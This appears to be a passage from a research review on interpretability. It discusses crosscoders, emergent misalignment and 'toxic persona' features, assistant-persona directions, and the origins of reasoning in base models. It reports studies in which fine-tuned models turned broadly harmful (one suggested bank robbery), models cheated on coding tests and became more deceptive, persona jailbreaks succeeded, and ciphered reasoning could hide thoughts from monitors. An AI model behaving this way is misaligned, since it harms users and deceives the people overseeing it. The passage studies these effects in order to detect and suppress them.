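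In the Claude-like models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared in synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real dictionaries are closer to the first case, since even the largest are too small for everything a model represents. BatchTopK prevents false exclusive latents but does not remove this bias, because a shared latent still represents a feature in both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary.

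Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the pressure by making about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents shared. These had identical directions in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could absorb the most common features. The exclusive latents then activated less often and were easier to interpret. When a base model was compared with its helpful version, most of them now concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour, roughly what one would expect post-training to teach.

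*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) took the opposite approach and reserved latents for each model. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so training puts no pressure on it to become shared.

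In a test with 2,048 synthetic concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. It also generally produced more false positives, either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. They applied the method to unrelated chat models and found, for instance, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't compare a base model with its chat version.

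The trade-off is worse for measuring reuse, because the researcher decides in advance how many latents belong to each model, so their number is no evidence of how much the models differ. A dictionary built with 5 per cent of its latents reserved would still have them if the two models were identical. Researchers therefore have to test separately, for each reserved latent, whether the other model has the feature too. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by learning a linear map between the two models' activations, using it to transfer a latent's direction to the other model, and checking whether steering with it had a similar effect there. The same test would suit latents that appear to be new in a chat model.

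### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, combines reserved latents with the idea behind difference SAEs. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original's:

L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_orig) − Σ z_j (d_ft,j − d_orig,j)‖²

The sum excludes shared latents, which make up 20 per cent of the dictionary. These latents help to reconstruct both activations but cannot be used to explain the difference. The training text also includes replies that the two models wrote to a sample of prompts, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

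Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, each narrowly fine-tuned to have a known quirk. The quirks included false beliefs about baking, a secret word to hint at, harmful financial advice and a fondness for cats learned from sequences of numbers. For each model, they steered with the three latents that had the most one-sided directions and read the text that activated those latents most strongly. By this test, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. The best alternative, a crosscoder with designated shared features, did so in six.

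To check whether the method finds differences where there are none, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On their scale, 0.5 means that a latent's two directions are equally long, and every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The one-sided latents in the ten test models are therefore unlikely to be products of the design. The control is useful but easy, because any real training run changes a model somewhat. As with the paired-token test, a harder control would compare a model with a copy given a little more pre-training.

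More surprisingly, steering the original models with the recovered latents could induce the fine-tuned behavior. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but it affirmed this claim when the latent was added. The latents for harmful advice likewise made the original models give harmful advice. The latent from the cat-loving model was less specific and mostly made the original model talk about animals in general. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice latent as a capability that the original model had but did not normally use.

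If that interpretation is right, even features selected for being specific to the fine-tuned model are reused from the original, but steering alone doesn't establish this. Narrow fine-tuning barely changes a model's later layers, so the original model can respond to a direction much as the fine-tuned model does, even if it never produced that direction itself. To show that the feature already existed, researchers would need to find ordinary text that activates it in the original model. Most of the original models were also already instruction-tuned, so the ten successes show that Delta-Crosscoder can find small changes. It still needs to be tested on the larger change from base model to assistant.

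## Experiments on the features behind the assistant's character

Delta-Crosscoder's steering results suggested that narrow fine-tuning uses features the original model already had. But its dictionaries were trained on activations that included those of the fine-tuned models, so they could not show where the features came from. A stronger test is to take features from a base model alone and check whether they control the post-trained assistant. OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, on models whose character had changed far more than one would expect from their fine-tuning data.

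### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which training on a narrow task can make a model's behavior harmful in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.

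For each field, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on each set, then asked each model 44 other questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

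After training on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. This suggests that the misalignment doesn't come simply from undoing safety training. According to the persona selection model, bad advice is what a malicious or reckless character would give, so training on it makes GPT-4o more likely to act like such a character.

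Reinforcement learning experiments fit this second explanation. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that gave higher scores to worse answers. The model became broadly misaligned in several of the fields they tested. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may have used a representation the model already had. Other personas, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", sometimes appeared in the misaligned models' written reasoning.

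### How the search found a "toxic persona"

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model of GPT-4o. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 were active on each token, and it learned from middle-layer activations on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They chose the base model because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form in pre-training. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the post-trained GPT-4o and to its misaligned versions, and searched for the latents responsible:

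1. They ran the models on the 44 evaluation questions and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning. For a stable order, they averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, and they kept the top 1,000 latents.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, adding the latent's direction at every token with 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.
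4. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" found ten latents that could make GPT-4o misaligned. The strongest was the "toxic persona" latent, number 10 in the ranking. Several others concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

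The search was easier because it started from questions already known to elicit the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents on the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. So these latents became more active on the bad advice as well as on the unrelated questions.

### What the latent responds to

Wang and colleagues examined the "toxic persona" latent in both the base model and the chat model. In the base model, the web documents that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage, German pilots in the Second World War joke about firing on country mansions. The latent stays active over long stretches of these documents and often peaks on words that look harmless on their own. This suggests that it represents the kind of speaker or scene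 more than any particular word.

In the chat model, the latent fired most strongly on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues used the latent's peak activation to detect these persona jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the latent more strongly than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group, so guessing would score 0.5.

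These observations support the claim that the direction has kept much of its meaning. But the two models were run on different texts, so the observations don't rule out feature drift. A stricter test would run both models on the same villains' speeches and jailbreaks and compare the latent's activations token by token, as Galichin and colleagues did for whole sets of latents.

### What steering did

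Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on power over other people. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The nine other latents also increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted, and the same latents had these effects across models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

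The toxic persona latent made the models recommend illegal acts more often without making their answers less factually accurate, while a latent for sarcasm and satire caused false answers. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single latent. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several pre-existing features in different mixtures. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents produce the behaviour.

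They also tested why fine-tuning would increase this latent's activation. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it assign higher probability to the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset and lower probability to the answers in almost every correct-advice dataset. Amplifying this one existing direction is therefore enough to reduce the training loss on bad advice, without any other change to the model. This directly supports the argument that training tends to adapt existing representations. The rise in the latent's activation suggests that fine-tuning took this route, but doesn't prove it.

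The latent also became more active before the behaviour appeared. When only 5 per cent of the code or health examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25 per cent bad examples for health and 75 per cent for code. One would expect this gradual rise in activation if training strengthened an existing feature. Similarly, GPT-4o scored zero for misalignment after learning to cheat on programming tests, but it was more deceptive than a comparison model and the latent was more active.

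The latent's activation also did not always match the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned code model for 35 steps on correct health advice reduced its misalignment to 0.5 per cent, but the latent's activation did not return to its original level. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, even though the latent activated little. Wang and colleagues think these models had a different problem, because most of their bad answers came with a general loss of coherence.

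### An old direction in a new role?

In terms of the four meanings of reuse, the experiment gives strong evidence that a direction from the base model exists in the post-trained model and has causal effects there. The SAE that supplied the direction was trained without any activations from a post-trained model, so post-training cannot have put the direction into its dictionary. This clearly improves on the work of Templeton and colleagues, who steered Claude with latents learned from an already post-trained model.

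All the steering was on post-trained models, so the experiment does not show that the direction had the same causal role before post-training. The base model might have used it mainly to track who is speaking in a document, and post-training could have connected it to the assistant's own choices, such as whether to recommend a crime. The difference between tracking a speaker and making that speaker's choices may be small for a model that predicts text, since predicting a villain's next line requires writing like a villain. Steering the base model while it continues a neutral story or forum thread would show whether the connection existed before post-training.

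Steering the original GPT-4o along this direction produced malicious answers, even though the model had not yet been trained on bad advice. The link between the direction and malicious answers must therefore have come from either pre-training or GPT-4o's ordinary post-training.

The experiment also can't show that fine-tuning added little, because the search considered only the base SAE's latents. Wang and colleagues expected representations to change little because their fine-tuning was short and narrow, and they suggest that longer training might require crosscoders. Their results show that features present before fine-tuning were sufficient to produce misalignment and that suppressing them reduced it, but fine-tuning could still have added other features that contributed.

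The causal finding also holds without an SAE. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues subtracted a smaller misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. This confirms that a single direction can control the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction arose in pre-training, because the vector came from a fine-tuned model.

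### Latents for a helpful assistant

If training on bad advice shifts weight towards malicious characters, it should also shift weight away from the usual assistant. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported a similar search of the same base-model SAE, this time starting from the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen the most. It numbered these from −1 downwards. Researchers then added each latent's direction back to the misaligned models.

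Many of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour concern answering questions or giving advice. The table compares some of them with latents whose activation rose.

| Latent | After bad advice | Web text that activates it most | Adding its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Rises | Quotations from morally questionable characters | Makes GPT-4o misaligned |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Rises | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Makes GPT-4o misaligned |
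| #−1, explanatory content | Falls | Instructions and explanations for consumers | Realigns misaligned models |
| #−505, directive advice | Falls | Strategic recommendations | Realigns them, with more incoherence |

Latent #−1 was the most effective. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. It is also the most active of the 2.1 million latents on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

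The chat-only latents that crosscoders found on template tokens could be new features or old concepts in a new position. Latent #−1 looks like an old concept in a new position, because its direction comes from the base model, where it responds to explanatory writing, and the chat model activates it when beginning to answer. A crosscoder might well have counted this use of the direction as a chat-only latent.

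However, latent #−1 would also have fired on the opening token if post-training had created a new "assistant" direction that overlapped with the one for explanatory writing. In the steering experiment, adding the old direction was enough to restore the assistant's normal behaviour, which makes a chance overlap less likely but doesn't rule out a new direction close to the old one. Comparing latent #−1 with the closest direction from an SAE trained on the chat model would show how much the direction had changed.

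Subtracting latent #−1, the assistant persona latent, from the original GPT-4o made its answers creative, abstract and whimsical rather than misaligned. Subtracting many of the realigning latents also caused little misalignment, whereas steering with the toxic and sarcastic latents could either cause or suppress it. OpenAI describes the misaligned personas as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against those personas. It also speculates that training a model into any new persona involves suppressing the default one, although it tested this only for misaligned personas.

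The origin of latent #−1 is less clear than that of the toxic persona. The web documents that activate it most strongly resemble ChatGPT's usual tone, and GPT-4o was pre-trained after ChatGPT's release. As with Qwen2.5, the base model may therefore have learned this feature partly from earlier assistants' text rather than from human characters.

### A replication on open models

Another team looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, which made them broadly misaligned, and measured the average change in activation at the last token before the reply. They then took the 200 SAE latents closest in direction to this change and tested them with steering. The most relevant latents were around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen.

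One Llama latent fired on prompts asking the assistant to play an evil character, and steering with it made the model propose a nuclear meltdown. Others fired on emotional manipulation and on requests for the opposite of a normal answer. In Qwen, the team found latents for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron. Removing ten selected latents at a single layer considerably reduced misalignment in each model, but did not eliminate it, and did not make the answers incoherent.

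This supports the causal part of the GPT-4o result on models that outside researchers can examine. It is weaker evidence about which stage of training produced the latents, because the SAEs were trained on the instruct models. The SAEs' training text was about 70 per cent general documents, 30 per cent conversations and roughly 0.5 per cent examples of misaligned behaviour. The experiment included no base model, so even a latent that fires on both Sauron and a malicious assistant could have formed during instruction tuning.

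Many of the misalignment latents also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. The team very tentatively suggested that ordinary post-training suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning partly reverses the suppression. If so, some of the increase after bad advice is a general effect of fine-tuning, and the comparison with good advice is needed to isolate the rest.

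In Llama, SAEs trained only on general documents yielded substantially fewer misalignment latents than SAEs trained with conversations, the same pattern that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found for refusal. A search with a base SAE trained on documents, like the one on GPT-4o, could therefore miss base-model features that matter mainly in conversations. This may have been less of a problem for the GPT-4o SAE because it was 16 times as wide and was trained on far more text.

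### Persona vectors

Researchers can also study character without an SAE, by asking a model to behave in two opposite ways and subtracting the activations. Chen and colleagues introduced this method for character traits in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". For a trait such as sycophancy:

v = mean of x over answers with the trait − mean of x over answers without it

Here x is the activation at each token of the answer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure to 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and a trait stayed in the analysis only if at least ten pairs of answers differed by 50 points or more.

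Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to steer traits and to detect shifts in character caused by fine-tuning. They also proposed steering during training to prevent unwanted shifts. These results fit the emergent misalignment experiments, since they suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's character by moving its activations along directions it already has. But extracting the vectors requires a model that follows system prompts, so the directions come from post-trained models. The experiments therefore show reuse between an assistant and its later fine-tuned versions, but don't test whether the assistant reuses directions from its base model.

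Chen and colleagues also decomposed persona vectors into SAE latents. This can break a broad trait into narrower features, which people can check against the text that activates them. It can also help show whether a trait predates assistant training, but only if the SAE was trained on the base model. The test would then resemble the attempt to rebuild the refusal direction from base-model latents. If a few latents that already responded to the trait in the base model could closely reconstruct the persona vector, that would support reuse of both direction and meaning.

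### Locating the assistant among other characters

Lu and colleagues also asked how the assistant relates to other characters a model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all in their post-trained versions. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for every role. They discarded answers in which the model failed to play the part and averaged the activations over the rest to obtain a role vector. The axis is another difference of averages:

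a = mean of x over default assistant answers − mean of the role vectors

They also ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors to find the directions along which the roles vary most. The leading component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model. The default assistant lay almost at one end of this component but far from the ends of the next nine. The roles in these models therefore differ mainly in how similar they are to the assistant.

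Moving activations along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it named Alibaba as its developer. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, which succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time without steering.

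Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a milder intervention called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along the axis, and τ is the minimum for that value. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 1.5 and τ is 2, the formula adds 0.5v to h. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already above 2, h stays the same. Capping activations in several later layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks.

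There is therefore good evidence that the axis has a causal role in post-trained models, and these models can evidently still take on other characters. In simulated conversations, they moved away from the assistant end of the axis when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Still, the role components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations on ordinary chat answers. Most of the remaining variance probably relates to the content and wording of the answers, and similarity along the axis is weak evidence about whether post-training changed the features for content and wording.

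### The same axis in base models

Lu and colleagues used two tests to see whether the axis exists before post-training. In the first, they ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers generated by the post-trained version, then recomputed the role vectors and components from the base model's activations. The three leading components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model. The leading component again separated assistant-like roles from the others.

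Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so this is strong evidence that the directions existed before post-training. The match is imperfect, since a similarity of 0.93 means that the base model's direction captures 86 per cent of the squared length of the post-trained one. The two versions' lists of the ten most extreme roles on the leading component share three roles: the bohemian, the bard and the engineer.

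Vectors for the same role were even closer, with similarities above 0.99, but a large shared average probably inflates this figure, as it does for the raw activations in the paired-token test. Lu and colleagues removed the average before computing the components, so the comparison of components doesn't have this problem.

Because both versions process the same text, this test supports shared directions and shared meaning more directly than the toxic persona experiment does. But a bard's answer and a consultant's answer differ in vocabulary and style, and the base model could separate them by those differences alone, without representing a character that it would adopt itself. One could check this by having the base model write its own stories with these characters and testing whether the same axis separates their dialogue.

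In the second test, Lu and colleagues examined the axis's causal role by using the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 continuations for each opening and steering strength.

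Steering towards the assistant led to more continuations about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer about religious or spiritual purposes. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

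Anthropic says more simply in its summary that the axes extracted from base and post-trained models looked very similar. For Gemma, the role vectors and components support this, since the base version also varied along a similar direction when it read the role-play answers. The steering test is weaker evidence because both axes came from post-trained models, and a base model can respond to a direction it rarely uses, as Du and colleagues showed in their study of refusal. For Llama, no similar evidence from role vectors and components supports the steering result.

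Steering the base models along the axis produced therapists and consultants, which also helps with a question left open by latent #−1. If the axis had come mainly from transcripts of earlier chatbots, steering would probably have produced more speakers who called themselves AI assistants. The human professions suggest that at least part of the assistant's character comes from people in the pre-training text. In the post-trained models, however, the same axis also affects whether the model calls itself an AI. This effect may have arisen in post-training, although the axis's direction and its association with helpfulness seem to predate it.

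## Reasoning models and heavier post-training

Most of the transfer tests used models with ordinary chat training, which mainly teaches a model how to answer. Developers train reasoning models to solve hard problems in fields such as mathematics, and these models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some learn through reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker that scores their solutions. Others are distilled models, which developers fine-tune on reasoning written by a stronger model. Both methods teach harder skills than chat training does, so they may be more likely to add new internal representations.

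### A base-model direction for backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they drop a line of thought, typically with the word "Wait", and try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. Their method had four steps:

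1. The distilled model wrote answers to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked.
2. Both models read these same answers, and the researchers recorded the activations at layer 10.
3. For each model, they computed a difference of averages, v = mean of x shortly before backtracking − mean of x at comparable positions in all the answers.
4. They added each vector to each model while it was writing, and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

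"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself, which suggests they capture something that leads to backtracking.

The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so projecting either one onto the other preserves about 55 per cent of its squared length.

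Ward and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Adding the average activation, or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, had much less effect than adding the backtracking vector. Random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but less often than the backtracking vector did. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the score of words like "wait" in the output. Vectors from later layers do, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

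Both models read identical text, so the experiment is good evidence for a shared direction, but it is less clear what the direction represents. It is active through much of the reasoning and is a poor detector of backtracking, since the model sometimes backtracks without it and often doesn't backtrack when it is present. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single model. The base model was also reading text full of another model's hesitations, so the direction may represent something like a writer's doubt. Decomposing it into latents from a base SAE, as suggested above for persona vectors, could test this.

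### How an old direction can have a new effect

A direction in the residual stream has an effect only if earlier layers add it to the stream and later layers respond to it. Post-training can change either step without changing the direction.

Suppose a later layer adds w · x to the score of the word "Wait", where x is the activation and w is a vector of learned weights. A feature for doubt has the unit vector v as its direction and is active with strength 3. In the base model, w · v is 0, so the feature doesn't affect the word's score. If fine-tuning changes the weights so that w · v is 1, the same feature adds 3 to the score and multiplies the odds of "Wait" by e³, or about 20.

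The activation x is identical in the two models. A base SAE at this layer would reconstruct it equally well in both, the same latents would fire, and a crosscoder would classify the feature as shared. These methods would correctly show that the direction and its meaning had survived, but they would not detect the new connection that changed the behaviour. An SAE at a later layer could detect the change, though perhaps only as an existing latent for "Wait" that fires more often. Ward and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because the base model has the direction but does not backtrack in response to it.

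Conversely, a base model may already respond to a direction but rarely activate it at the right moment, and post-training may change the earlier layers so that they activate it when needed. The refusal experiments of Du and colleagues seem to fit this pattern better, since the post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model.

### Steering a base model through a solution

If a base model already has the responses and lacks only the timing, supplying the timing from outside should make it reason well. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hybrid of two models. They first sorted 430,122 sentences of written reasoning into kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To do this, they averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained SAEs on the averages,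 with only 5 to 50 latents so that each latent acted as a category. Between 10 and 20 categories described the reasoning fairly well.

For each category, the researchers searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentences in that category. They also trained a general vector, the bias vector, on a random sample of the reasoning. The base model then wrote the solutions. At each token, the reasoning model processed the text so far, its SAE identified the category that should come next, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

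The measure is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, a set of competition-level problems, they found:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
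| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled from R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled from R1 | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled from R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

In the best case, steering 12 per cent of the tokens closed 91 per cent of the gap without changing the base model's weights. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pre-training supplies most of the reasoning mechanisms and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use them.

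Their control experiments on the same pair give less support to the claim about timing. The bias vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4 to 76.8 per cent, closing 58 per cent of the gap. Adding the category vectors at random moments gave 77.8 per cent, and adding random vectors gave 77.2. Using the right vectors at the right time contributed about 7 of the 21 points gained. The bias vector mostly captures style, such as more self-contained and instructive explanations. Its large effect is still evidence that the base model could already solve many of these problems, but not that the model lacked timing.

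The reasoning model helped choose each token as well as the category. The researchers tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from this selection. The run with random vectors barely improved on the bias vector, which limits this concern if that run selected tokens in the same way. But random vectors may seldom have produced a better token to select. Fixing the steering strength in advance would remove this doubt.

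Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction in the Llama pair. Steering closed 56 per cent of the gap between the two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but almost none of the gap on MATH500. So the distilled model inherited at least one direction relevant to reasoning, but no one has shown that the base model could do the harder mathematics.

Venhoff and colleagues suggest that steering directions are less clean in small models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* also found a strong effect of size within one model family. Fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces from R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. Large base models may contain more of what reasoning requires, in which case small ones would have to learn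 more from distillation. The steering results can't separate the effect of size from that of model family, because both of the larger base models were Qwen models.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning may preserve more of the base model than distillation does. On MATH500, steering Qwen2.5-32B closed 91 per cent of its gap to the model trained with reinforcement learning and 57 per cent of its gap to the distilled model. On GSM8K, it closed 58 per cent of the gap to the reinforcement learning model and 82 per cent of the gap to the distilled one, but these gaps were only 3.8 and 2.2 points, too small for the percentages to mean much. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found a similar contrast in the features of Qwen models.

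A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model itself produces, so at first it strengthens things the model already does occasionally. Distillation, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce text that its base model might never have written. Long reinforcement learning could still take a model far beyond its starting point, because each round builds on answers that earlier rounds made possible.

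According to Venhoff and colleagues, Troitskii and colleagues trained crosscoders, a kind of dictionary, on a distilled R1 model and found some features that make the word "wait" more likely and others that make it less likely. Both kinds affected the reasoning that followed, but we can't tell from this result whether the base model had these features.

Very small updates to the weights offer another kind of evidence. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two vectors, a and b:

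W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter measures how strongly the direction a is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of b to the output. Venhoff and colleagues report that Ward and other researchers recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance with such adapters, and found interpretable reasoning features in the adapters' activations. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* also reports large gains from a rank-1 adapter in a 32-billion-parameter model. An update this small has little capacity to add new concepts, but it could connect existing directions in new ways. However, the base model may not have used a or b, and the unrecovered performance may depend on larger changes.

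*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (July 2026) describes a broader change. It models a chain of reasoning as switches between discrete internal states inferred from activations. In models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training produced more differentiated patterns of switching, and the paper concludes that training reorganises the model's dynamics globally. Yet transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. Both findings are compatible with old features becoming active in a new order. The analysis of states does not include the comparison of dictionaries needed to find out whether the features themselves were new.

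### Skills that pre-training barely covers

Pre-training text contains a great deal of mathematics, but reuse should be harder for skills that rarely appear in it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Elizabeth Donoway as evidence that post-training can teach something new. In that study, small pre-trained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

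Other chess experiments suggest the same conclusion. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, taught language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters to propose legal moves and solve chess problems by fine-tuning them on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), updating all of a model's weights worked better than low-rank updates, which are similar to the rank-1 adapter but somewhat larger. The paper interprets this as confirmation that chess puzzles require new knowledge. The evidence is indirect, since training settings can also make a low-rank update do worse, but the contrast with the reasoning adapters is what we would expect if chess required more new learning.

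However, Marks and colleagues cite a study that suggests post-training relies on existing skills. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) studied whether models can reason in ciphered text, which could hide their reasoning from human monitors. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data. If new skills are this hard to teach, post-training that succeeds quickly is probably drawing on skills the model already had.

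The chess and encryption results are consistent. Both suggest that adding a skill missing from pre-training takes a lot of training, and that whether a model learns it may depend on how much training it gets. Neither result shows whether the model needs new features. A model that learns chess could form a new direction for a pinned piece, or it could learn the skill without new features by combining the directions it already has for pieces, lines and threats.

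### Measuring how much training teaches

Test scores can't distinguish a skill that a base model lacks from one that it has but doesn't show. The score may be equally low before fine-tuning and equally high afterwards. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs along the way:

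EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. If loss is measured in bits, the sum is the length of a message that would transmit all the training answers to someone who has the same starting model and updates it in the same way. Subtracting n · L removes the part of that length that comes from what even the trained model could not predict.

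Two hypothetical models take a test with four options per question. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits after 10,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after only 10 examples, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training. Its loss averages 0.75 bits above the final value, so its EDL is 7,500 bits. The models have identical scores before and after training, but a few bits were enough to bring out the ability in the first, while the second had to learn it.

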